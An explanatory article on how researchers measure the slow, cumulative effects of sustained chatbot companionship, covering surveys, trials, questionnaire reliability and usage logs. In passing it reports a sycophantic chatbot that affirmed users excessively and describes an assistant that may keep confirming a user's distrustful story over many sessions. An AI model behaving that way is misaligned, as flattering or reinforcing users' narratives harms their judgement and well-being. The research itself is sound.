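# Measuring the cumulative long-term effects of sustained chatbot companionship

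## What is a cumulative effect, and why do short tests miss it?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in writing or speech. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce fluent replies. People use them mostly for practical tasks such as looking things up and drafting text, but many also turn to them for company, emotional support or something like a friendship or romance. *Companion use* covers all of these social and emotional uses, whether or not the company behind the chatbot sells it for that purpose. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce every evening is a companion user, and so is someone with a simulated partner on Replika or Character.AI, two services that specialise in invented characters.

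Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, questioned 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025, in a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. A third of them (33%) said that at some point in the previous twelve months they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT accounted for most of this: 68% of the companion users named one, while 5% named a product designed for companionship. Those last two figures are shares of the users, who could tick several products, as a chart note in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of Kirk's co-authors work.)

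US estimates vary considerably with the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) put the share using them for companionship at 4%. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of internet-using US adults had used a language model for social, emotional and personal purposes.

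The British figure may be too high for a different reason. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Enock and Margetts (2026) also used Prolific for *Large Language Models in the UK*, and 92.7% of their 2,002 respondents had used a chatbot, against 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey that they cite. People who answer online surveys for money probably use chatbots more than other people do. Company statistics don't settle the matter because they count conversations rather than people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were emotional or personal in nature, but nobody can convert that into a share of people without knowing who had the conversations.

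In Enock and Margetts' survey, 55.5% of people who used chatbots at least weekly had started more than a year earlier. Of all the weekly users, 31% sought personal or emotional support. For many users, then, the effects that matter are those of a year or more of use, and very few tests run that long.

### Effects that fade, grow or add up

A *cumulative effect* is a change in a person that builds up over repeated use and may not show after one session. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why timing matters. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious or exploring a topic. Ten mentions spread across ten weekly sessions may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is about the same.

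Some effects are immediate and then fade. Relief from loneliness could be one of them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that experiments have found temporary relief after a single session and over a week, but these results don't show whether people would still feel relief in the sixth month. A short test of a fading effect overstates its long-term benefit or harm.

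Other effects start near zero and grow with repetition. Both kinds can occur in the same people at the same time. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the extra appeal of a warmer chatbot shrank while sadness at parting from it grew.

The chance of a rare event, such as a mental health crisis, also adds up over many conversations, even if nothing about the user changes gradually. If one conversation in 100,000 sets off a crisis, someone who talks to the chatbot every day has roughly a 0.4% chance of a crisis within a year, and among a million such people about 3,600 would have one. A trial in which 1,000 people hold 20 conversations each would have only an 18% chance of recording a single case. This arithmetic assumes that every conversation is equally risky and independent of the ones before, which may well be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training chatbots towards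 long-run well-being, describes families who saw weeks of mounting reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep before an emergency, and rarely one catastrophic reply. In such cases, the gradual changes probably made a crisis more likely with each conversation.

An effect that builds over time can be beneficial, as when someone slowly gains confidence or learns to handle a difficult relationship. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that an assessment must therefore name a specific bad outcome and examine whether chatbot use contributes to it. The paper gives the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story until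 alternatives become harder to consider. The paper describes this as a possibility and offers no evidence on how often it happens.

A reviewer who looked at the replies one at a time would pass every one of them, and most chatbot tests assess replies more or less one at a time. The benchmark in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which scores chatbots on undesirable social behaviour, uses conversations of at most five turns. The earlier replies in those conversations come from ChatGPT, not the model under test, so the benchmark cannot measure how a model's own answers steer a conversation. Reviews cited in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) find that single-turn, single-session evaluations also dominate in mental health. Such tests are good at catching a dangerous answer, but they cannot establish that a chatbot is safe, or helpful, for someone who uses it for a year.

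### Three ways to study users

In a *cross-sectional survey*, researchers question many people once. The survey may show that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users, but there are several possible explanations. Chatbot use may have made the heavy users lonely. Lonely people may have sought out a chatbot, which is *reverse causation*. Or something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, may have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use, which is *confounding*.

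In a *panel study*, researchers question the same people more than once, so they can see which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* follows more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months and tests both directions. Knowing the order helps with reverse causation but does less about confounding, since a divorce can increase someone's chatbot use in March and their loneliness in June. Panels also lose participants over time, which is called *attrition*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and got answers from 439 of them about a year later.

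In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets which treatment, such as a warm chatbot or a cool one. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in age, loneliness, bereavements and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from luck. This is the best protection against confounding and reverse causation, but trials tend to be short. Mitchell and colleagues describe five controlled studies of chatbot use, of which four lasted three or four weeks and the longest lasted 12. They add that participants who know researchers are logging their conversations may not talk as they would at home.

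### What a four-week trial can see

How much the short duration matters depends on two statistics. The *standard deviation* (SD) describes how much people differ from one another. The *standard error* describes how far an estimate, such as an average, is likely to be from the true value because the study included only some of the people it could have. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives an example with blood sugar. In a sample of 36 people, the mean is 106 and the SD is 30, so about 95% of individuals fall within two SDs of the mean, between 46 and 166. The standard error of the mean is 30 divided by the square root of 36, which is 5. The 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the true average, therefore runs from 96 to 116. More participants would shrink the standard error but leave the SD about the same.

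Psychologists often express effects in standard deviations (SD) so that results from different questionnaires can be compared. If a chatbot made its users 0.01 SD lonelier each week, that would be a twentieth of a point per week on a questionnaire with an SD of 5 points. After a four-week trial, the users would be 0.04 SD lonelier than a comparison group.

Give the trial 500 people in each group (each *arm*), and suppose that people's loneliness at the end has a correlation of 0.8 with their own loneliness at the start. A correlation of 0 would mean that the starting scores were useless for predicting the final ones, and 1 that they predicted them perfectly. Adjusting for the starting scores removes much of the noise from stable differences between people. The sample-size formula in Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated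 assessment*, implies a standard error, in SD units, of

√(2 × (1 − r²) / n) = √(2 × (1 − 0.64) / 500) ≈ 0.038,

where r is the correlation and n the number of people per arm. By the usual convention the researchers would report an effect only if their estimate lay about two standard errors from zero, or 0.074 SD. The true effect is 0.04. The trial would detect it less than one time in five.

A correlation of 0.8 is a generous assumption. Walters and colleagues collected 464 such correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower values when more time separated the two measurements. At 0.50, the standard error rises to 0.055 and the chance of detecting the effect falls to about one in nine.

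Real trials have the same difficulty. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of a warmer chatbot on emotional health after four weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 SD. A drift of 0.01 SD a week in either direction would total 0.04 SD by then, which is inside that interval, so the trial could have missed a slow benefit or a slow harm.

If the drift continued at the same pace for 52 weeks, it would reach 0.52 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 70th percentile for loneliness. This assumes a constant pace, which the four-week result doesn't guarantee. The drift may instead slow as the novelty wears off, people use the chatbot less, or friends notice and step in. The table compares a steady drift with one in which each week's increase is 10% smaller than the last.

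| Weeks of use | Steady drift (SD) | Weakening drift (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 26 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 52 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

No trial of ordinary size could distinguish these two scenarios at four weeks, but at a year they differ by a factor of five. Multiplying a four-week result by 13 therefore can't replace measuring the effect at one year.

Enlarging the trial is of limited help, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. For an 80% chance of detecting 0.04 SD, even with the generous correlation, the trial would need about 3,500 people per arm. A year-long trial of the steady drift would need only about 44 per arm at a correlation of 0.50, before any allowance for dropouts. If the drift weakened as in the right-hand column, the year-long trial would need well over a thousand. An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed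 among users. A drift of 0.01 SD a week might mean that everybody is getting slightly lonelier, or that a tenth of the users are getting lonelier ten times as fast while the rest stay the same.

### How far gambling and gaming can serve as a model

Gambling and video games have much in common with companion use, and researchers in those fields have studied slow harms for much longer. People take part voluntarily and repeatedly, most of them in moderation and a small minority very heavily. In *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), people with AI companions reported spending an average of 5.5 hours a week with them, but answers ranged from five minutes to 63 hours. Companies hold the best records of behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues point out for chatbot conversations, so outside researchers in all these areas struggle to get access.

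*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) treats chatbot addiction as a new technology addiction, to be studied alongside gaming and social media, but accepts that cases are relatively rare and research is limited. During a Character.AI outage, AISI found that posts on a Reddit forum for the service rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, with many users describing anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms that resemble withdrawal. This is weak evidence of addiction, because people who post on a fan forum are not typical users, and customers of any popular service complain when it breaks.

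The comparison is weaker for the product itself because a chatbot, unlike a roulette wheel, composes its answer to fit what the user has just said and, where memory is switched on, can carry details from one session into the next. Li and colleagues suspect that this creates a tighter feedback loop between user and system than a social media feed does, but they call it a hypothesis about design. Kirk and colleagues found in their trial that giving the chatbot a memory made little difference to most outcomes. They also note that a larger dose usually deepens an addiction, whereas their warmest chatbot put people off.

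Part of the harm from gambling is also visible in the company's own data, because an account shows deposits and losses. A chat log has no comparable entry for a friendship that lapsed. Most companion use takes place on general-purpose chatbots, so the log also mixes it with conversations about recipes, homework and spreadsheets.

Finally, chatbots change while people are using them. Online games do too, but changes to a chatbot can affect the behaviour that a study is about. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Someone in a panel study from 2023 to 2025 may have used the same app throughout but ended up talking to a noticeably warmer chatbot.

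## What counts as harm, and how is it scored?

Studies of companion use can only find the effects that their questionnaires cover. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 US adults through a four-week trial of ChatGPT and scored four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. *Emotional dependence* means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when it is unavailable. *Problematic use* is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. Other researchers also measure depression, anxiety and general well-being. Psychologists developed most of these questionnaires before people used chatbots for companionship, and some of the questions fit companion users badly.

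### Loneliness, company and mood

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness with the UCLA-8, a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People read eight statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out", and answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (often). The researchers reverse the scores for the two positive items and average all eight. The result reflects how lonely people feel, so someone with a large family can score higher than someone who is content living in isolation. One item, "I am an outgoing person", describes a personality trait that a few months of chatbot use would probably not change, so including it makes the average less sensitive to real change in the other seven.

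The Lubben-6, from the Lubben Social Network Scale, counts people instead. In the version that Fang and colleagues used, respondents report how many relatives they have seen or heard from since last week, how many they could talk to about private matters and how many they could call on for help, then answer the same three questions about friends. Each answer is scored from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more). The higher scores cover ranges, so someone whose circle of close friends shrinks from eight to five keeps the same score. The score also stays the same for someone who used to spend every evening with a sister and now texts her on Sundays. The questions about friends include online friends, and the wording doesn't exclude chatbots, so a companion user could count theirs.

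Neither questionnaire measures *displacement*, which happens when time with a chatbot replaces time with other people. To measure it, researchers have to ask how many hours people spend on each, preferably day by day, because few people can say how long they spent with friends last month. Less time with other people isn't always harmful, since someone may be spending less time with a bullying partner. In Fang and colleagues' trial, average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year may explain both changes, but a study that scored only loneliness would have shown an improvement and missed the fall in contact.

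Many surveys measure depression and anxiety with the PHQ-4. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a study of Saudi women, describes its four questions, which cover nervousness, uncontrollable worry, low mood and loss of interest over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 2 or less counts as normal. The PHQ-4 is short enough to repeat often, but it is a screening test and can't diagnose either condition. If the surveys are six months apart, it will also miss a bad month in between. It has no questions about suicidal thoughts, mania or delusions, so it could miss the most serious emergencies.

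A low depression score doesn't mean that life is going well. The WHO-5, the World Health Organization's well-being index, measures how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested and found their days interesting. It gives a score from 0 to 100 but doesn't cover relationships. The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving covers relationships, purpose, learning, accomplishment and a sense of control over one's life. It could identify a user who feels happier but no longer belongs to any community. But its 54 items are a lot for people to answer every month.

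Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with five statements from a scale about dependence on other people, replacing the person with "the chatbot". The statements are strongly worded. One refers to an "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot becomes distant, and another to being unable to bear losing access. After a week of use, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who would just miss the chatbot for a few days would probably disagree with most of the statements, so the scale may not detect early dependence.

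### How gambling criteria became questions about chatbots

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) traces scales of problematic use to the diagnostic criteria for alcohol and drug disorders. These criteria include failed attempts to cut down, *tolerance* (needing more to get the same effect), *withdrawal* (discomfort or distress without the substance) and continued use despite the consequences. Psychiatrists adapted them to gambling and then to video games. Of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, while the World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder (Vasiliu, 2026, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*). Neither manual includes a disorder of chatbot use.

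In 2024, Yu, Chen and Yang published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which they developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Most of its 11 statements are close to the gaming criteria. The table lists all 11 beside the nine DSM criteria for each of the older conditions.

| Sign | Gambling disorder | Internet gaming disorder | Statement in the ChatGPT scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Yes | Yes | Constant lingering thoughts about the chatbot |
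| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Anxiety or irritability without access |
| Tolerance | Yes | Yes | Spending more and more time on it |
| Failure to cut down | Yes | Yes | Unsuccessful attempts to use it less |
| Escape from bad moods | Yes | Yes | Using it to relieve helplessness or anxiety |
| Concealment | Yes | Yes | Deceiving family, friends or therapists about use |
| Relationship, job or studies at risk | Yes | Yes | None |
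| Loss of other interests | No | Yes | Losing interest in activities once enjoyed |
| Continuing despite problems | No | Yes | Excessive use despite problems |
| Chasing losses | Yes | No | None |
| Relying on others for money | Yes | No | None |

The other three statements are about opening the chatbot without meaning to, putting off necessary tasks and losing sleep. Leaving out the criteria about money makes sense for a chatbot. The lack of a question about relationships is a more serious gap, because damage to relationships, such as losing a partner over a chatbot, is one of the main worries about companion use.

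Later researchers have changed the scale, which makes their results hard to compare. Fang and colleagues kept the 11 statements but offered five answers instead of four. Suh and colleagues also offered five answers, but averaged the responses instead of adding them up. They added a statement about becoming fully absorbed and removed the ones about anxiety without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar topics. That was reasonable within their study, but the two removed statements are the scale's most direct measures of withdrawal and loss of control. Suh and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with any published cut-off.

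The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has at least two Turkish versions. One keeps the original four answer options, while *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) describes its version as having five. Vasiliu's review gives the maximum score of the four-option version as 55, but the correct maximum is 44, since a score of 55 is possible only with five options.

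Vasiliu counted at least seven scales for problematic or dependent chatbot use, and there are more. The 20-item scale in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has separate sections for loss of control, withdrawal, mood and negative effects. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* rewords a six-item scale about conversational AI to cover all generative AI, so a person who can't stop making pictures might score as high as one who can't stop talking to a companion.

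With so many instruments, estimates of how common the problem is vary widely. Vasiliu cites a study that found addictive patterns in 32.7% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates, and another that found AI dependence in 17% of Chinese adolescents and, a semester later, in 24%. Seven (6%) of the 114 US adults in Suh and colleagues' survey scored above the midpoint for problematic use. Because these studies questioned different people with different scales and cut-offs, the figures are weak evidence of which country has the bigger problem.

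### The dispute over the word addiction

Researchers who speak of chatbot addiction point to people who have lost control of their use and suffered for it. The study of three types of chatbot addiction mentioned earlier drew on 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that some users described a chatbot that dominated their thoughts and interfered with daily responsibilities, and that some had tried to quit and failed. In the Taiwanese study, people with higher scores for problematic use reported more depression and distress.

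Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and rule out love themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. The harm to his daily life seems real, but one case can't show whether the chatbot or his depression caused it, and he improved without giving up the chatbot.

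Sceptics doubt that such reports add up to a new disorder. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none demonstrates a distinct behavioural addiction. They argue that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder, and that use is problematic only if people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm.

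The same review disputes that users are truly attached to chatbots. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to them when distressed, feels secure enough because of them to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Other researchers see more evidence of attachment to chatbots. Harvard D3 summarises work that calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" and cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* includes interviews with 25 Replika users, among whom updates and glitches could set off grief over a lost bond.

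Attachment to a chatbot should not count as a harm in itself, because it could do someone good by making them braver in the rest of their life. A closeness rating can't show whether this happens, though grief is evidence of distress at separation. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) takes a middle position, finding that chatbots share some features of close relationships, such as frequent and varied conversation, and can make people feel supported.

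The review's negative conclusion also has limits. The review covers literature only up to 2025 and describes its 12 studies as a non-exhaustive set, and the records of the original search no longer exist. It shows that those studies fail to establish an addiction, but it does not show that no one is addicted.

A deeper problem, Vasiliu argues, is that a high score on the questionnaires can't prove that chatbot use is an addiction, because the questions come from existing addiction scales and that assumption is built into them. Someone in the first weeks of a romance might also keep thinking about the other person, spend more and more time with them, put off chores and lose sleep. To show a distinct disorder, researchers would need clinical interviews as well as evidence that the loss of control persists and that depression or another condition doesn't explain it better.

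Researchers can measure slow harm without settling much of this dispute. They can ask whether people have tried and failed to cut down, whether their sleep, work or relationships have suffered, and whether they keep using the chatbot anyway, without deciding what to call the result. Vasiliu proposes a similar provisional list but adds using the chatbot to cope with distress. That addition seems a mistake, because people would also use a helpful chatbot to cope.

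Heavy use alone is not evidence of harm either. A housebound person may talk to a chatbot for three hours a day because it makes the day better, and may stop easily when a visitor arrives. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which highly involved players had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely people who played casually. In Suh and colleagues' survey, the correlation between frequency of use and problematic use was 0.44, so differences in frequency accounted for only about a fifth (0.44²) of the variation in problematic use. Even that may be too high, because the scale includes a statement about spending progressively more time with chatbots, which anyone who has recently discovered a useful tool could agree with.

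### How much change is real?

Questionnaire scores vary between occasions even when nothing important has changed, because people misread an item, have a bad morning or hesitate between "rarely" and "sometimes". *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than such noise, so a reliability of 1 would mean no noise. Researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how closely the answers to different items agree. They can also repeat the questionnaire after a short interval and correlate the two sets of scores. *Financial and Other Life Stressors, Psychological Distress, and Food and Beverage Consumption*, a study of Californian students, cites repeat-test figures of 0.79 for the two depression questions in the PHQ-4 and 0.81 for the two anxiety questions.

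Reliability determines how far one person's score must move before the change is unlikely to be noise. At the start of Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness had a mean of 2.22 and an SD of 0.77 on the scale from 1 to 4. Suppose that its reliability is 0.85. The typical error in a single score is then

0.77 × √(1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.30.

A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in the difference is

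0.30 × √2 ≈ 0.42.

By the usual 95% convention, a *reliable change* must exceed 1.96 times this error, or about 0.83 points. On eight items, a respondent would have to move one step, such as from "rarely" to "sometimes", on seven of them. The threshold would be 1.17 points with a reliability of 0.70, and 0.48 points with a reliability of 0.95.

Slow effects are hard to detect by this standard. The steady drift in the previous section, 0.52 SD in a year, comes to 0.40 points here, less than half the change needed to stand out in one person's scores. In a group of 500 people, however, the individual errors largely cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.02 points in the average change. A panel study can therefore detect a drift too small to detect reliably in any one participant's scores. Surveying each person three times at the start and three times at the end would lower the individual threshold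 to about 0.48 points if the errors were independent.

The loneliest participants can't show a reliable worsening, because anyone who starts above 3.17 has less than 0.83 points left before the top of the scale. If scores follow a bell curve, this affects about one participant in nine. If a company surveyed a million users twice and nobody had changed, about 25,000 would still wrongly appear reliably lonelier, so a single alarming score is a reason to survey that person again.

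Reliable scores can still mislead if people start to interpret a question differently. *Measurement invariance* is the requirement that people with the same level of loneliness give the same answers in every survey, or *wave*, and in every group that researchers compare. One UCLA-8 statement is "I can find companionship when I want it". A man with few friends might answer "rarely" in January. By June he has a chatbot, thinks of it as company and answers "often", although he still feels left out and isolated. Changing that one answer lowers his loneliness score by 0.25 points, or a third of an SD.

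To check for this, researchers fit a model in which each item relates to the underlying trait in the same way at every wave, and compare it with a model in which that relationship can change. If the stricter model fits clearly worse, at least one item has shifted, and researchers can drop it or adjust for it. Whether the new answer is an error depends on what the study is meant to measure. Some of the improvement may be real if the study is about feeling lonely, but if it is about human company, the item no longer measures that.

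The check works only if the items measure one thing. Tiring and İslamoğlu's Turkish scale had a high alpha, 0.91, but a model with a single underlying trait fitted their data badly. The CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.82, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The RMSEA, another index, was 0.178, more than twice the usual limit of 0.08. The paper nevertheless calls the scale valid and reliable. Its 301 participants probably answered consistently, but a single total may combine two or more problems that could develop differently over a year.

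Emotional dependence and problematic use also have no true baseline, since nobody can depend on a chatbot they have never used. Fang and colleagues first measured both after a week of the trial, so any dependence that had formed by then became part of their baseline.

### Benefits and smaller harms

The choice of outcomes can bias a study towards finding harm. Most people begin near the bottom of the scales for dependence and problematic use, so their scores can rise much further than they can fall. A study that used only these scales could find harm or no effect but hardly any benefit. A systematic review by psychologists at Singapore Management University, as summarised by the university, lists emotional support, enjoyment, personal development and community participation among the benefits of AI companionship. Loneliness and well-being scales can capture some of these because scores can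 move in either direction. To find the others, researchers would have to ask whether users had learned something, joined a group or had a conversation they had been dreading. One person may sleep less but feel better supported, and a single overall score would hide both changes.

Many harms are too small for any diagnosis, such as losing an hour's sleep on weeknights, leaving a friend's messages unanswered, or putting off a job application again. Gambling researchers already allow for this with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has categories for low and moderate risk below problem gambling. Average scores for chatbot use can hide such harms. Someone taking Suh and colleagues' ten-item version might strongly agree that chatbots make them lose sleep and put off necessary tasks, and strongly disagree with everything else. Their average would be 1.8 out of 5, which would place them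 among the 78% of participants whose answers looked untroubled.

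## How can exposure to a chatbot be measured?

To link loneliness or lost sleep to companion use, researchers need to know how much and what kind of chatbot use each person has had. This is the person's *exposure*, and it always refers to a stated period, such as the past month. The *dose* is the amount or strength of exposure at one time, such as 20 minutes on Tuesday evening. Researchers can measure use through surveys or *logs*, the time-stamped records of conversations that chatbot companies keep. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can also download their own logs and donate them to a study.

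| Measure | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Logs | Time stamps don't distinguish reading from a break |
| Messages | Logs | A one-word reply counts the same as a long confession |
| Sessions | Logs | The count depends on how long a pause ends a session |
| Days used | Logs | Five minutes counts the same as five hours |
| Tenure (time since first use) | Logs, plus a survey about other products | Includes months without any use |
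| Time of day | Logs | Researchers need to know the user's time zone |
| Share of social time | Survey or diary | People must estimate two amounts |
| Purpose | Both | One conversation can have several purposes |
| Self-disclosure | Both | Willingness to confide differs from actually confiding |
| The chatbot's behaviour | Logs with replies and model version | Someone has to rate the replies |

### Time and tenure

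Time spent with the chatbot is the most obvious measure. In a four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues, participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes, while people with the more engaging of two voice versions averaged 6.16. Over four weeks, the overall average adds up to about two and a half hours, which a heavy companion user might reach in one evening.

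Minutes of use are harder to work out from donated logs. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 138,000 ChatGPT conversations from 300 users averaged only six turns but lasted 16.6 hours on average (SD 198.7 hours), presumably because users went back to old conversations after days or weeks. Researchers therefore have to divide conversations into sessions. Suppose someone sends messages at 21:00, 21:10, 21:50 and 22:00. If a pause of more than 30 minutes ends a session, they had two sessions totaling 20 minutes. If the cutoff is an hour, they had one session of 60 minutes.

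How long someone has used a chatbot is easy to ask about, but it is a poor substitute for their total use. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,834 messages that 52 US adults had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022, and found that the number of messages per person doubled each year. If someone's use has doubled every year for three years, multiplying their current yearly rate by three gives about 2.4 times the true total. The study recruited people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, so other people's use may have grown more slowly.

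Time of day matters because half an hour with a chatbot at 2 a.m. may reduce sleep, unlike half an hour at lunch. Researchers need a survey to measure the share of social time spent with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users for their average daily time with chatbots and, at follow-up, with people in person. Both questions offered six bands, from "less than 10 minutes" to "more than 3 hours". Someone who reports one to two hours with chatbots and 31 to 60 minutes with people could be spending from 50% to 79% of that combined time with chatbots.

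### Purpose, disclosure and the chatbot's replies

Asking people for their main purpose in using a chatbot can miss a lot of companion use. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of Character.AI users, 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% described a companion when asked about the relationship in their own words. Of those who donated their conversations, 92.9% had at least one that involved companionship. Zhang and colleagues also first asked people to choose one purpose, then let them rate each purpose separately at follow-up. The ratings are more informative, but the change makes it hard to tell whether companion use grew.

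Researchers should also measure exposure separately from attachment. Zhang and colleagues' "intensity" scale combines daily minutes with statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available." A person who spends ten minutes a day with a character they love could score as high as a heavy user who feels little attachment. If people with high scores have lower well-being, researchers can't tell from the scale whether time or attachment is responsible. Similarly, the self-disclosure questions measure how easy people find it to confide in a chatbot, not how much they have told it.

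Researchers can learn from logs what people confided, but they have to classify the messages first. They usually use a language model for this, with uneven results. Cheng and colleagues checked their model's labels against those of two human experts. When the model labelled a message as a request for a judgement, each expert agreed with the label 90% of the time. When it labelled a message as a request to interpret the user or another person, one expert agreed only 30% of the time and the other 47%.

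When a model analyses the conversations, its instructions also affect the results. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) analysed 48,495 conversations from 82 people and flagged 73.2% of the participants for over-reliance on AI in managing their emotions and work. But the program produced three "red flags" for every participant and was instructed to use a "slightly ruthless" tone, so this figure doesn't show how common over-reliance is.

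An hour with a businesslike chatbot is a different exposure from an hour with an affectionate one. Because chatbots change, logs should include the model version and, if users consent, the replies. The replies can also change what users ask for. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment with 1,015 people and found that those with a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed them excessively, asked it for judgements and decisions more often.

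Chatbot studies could record events as well as hours, as a study of a video game has done. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) describes a research version of PowerWash Simulator, a game about pressure washing. It logged ten kinds of event, such as finishing a task, for 11,080 players. Up to six times an hour, it also showed players one question about their well-being or the experience of playing. A chatbot could likewise ask users how they feel after a conversation about loneliness and after one about recipes, though probably much less often.

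### How well do people know their own use?

People can overestimate one measure of their use and underestimate another. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' survey answers with their logs. About 60% of users chose a range that contained their actual time on the app, within a 25% margin, and nearly all the others overestimated it. For frequency of use, 74% were about right, and two-thirds of the rest underestimated it. Researchers therefore can't correct survey answers by assuming that everyone overestimates their use.

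There is less evidence on chatbots. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT logs. Minutes per session were similar, and survey respondents reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs contained. The survey and logs differed much more on how people used ChatGPT. The share of respondents who described their typical prompt as a paragraph was 54 percentage points higher than in the logs, which contained many more one-line prompts. The study did not match answers to logs person by person, so it can't show how accurate any individual was. If some respondents overestimated their minutes and others underestimated them, the two groups might still have looked similar.

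When Cheng and colleagues compared participants' self-reports with their chat logs, only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role in which they used chatbots most often. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking and underestimate how often they asked the chatbot what to think or do. Some of the mismatch may come from the labelling errors described above, although 92% of participants agreed that the report on their logs was accurate. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people, who on average used AI more than they thought. Those experiments involved simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking, which may be less noticeable to people than an hour-long conversation about a divorce. None of these studies compares the time companion users remember spending with a chatbot with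 their own logs over a year.

Survey answers can be accurate even when they don't match the logs. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, more teachers reported using a chatbot than appeared in its logs. But 40% said they had shared their phones so that colleagues could use it. A teacher who borrowed a phone could truthfully report use that the logs attributed to the phone's owner. Logs from one product also miss conversations on others, so a user who moves from Replika to ChatGPT may appear to have quit.

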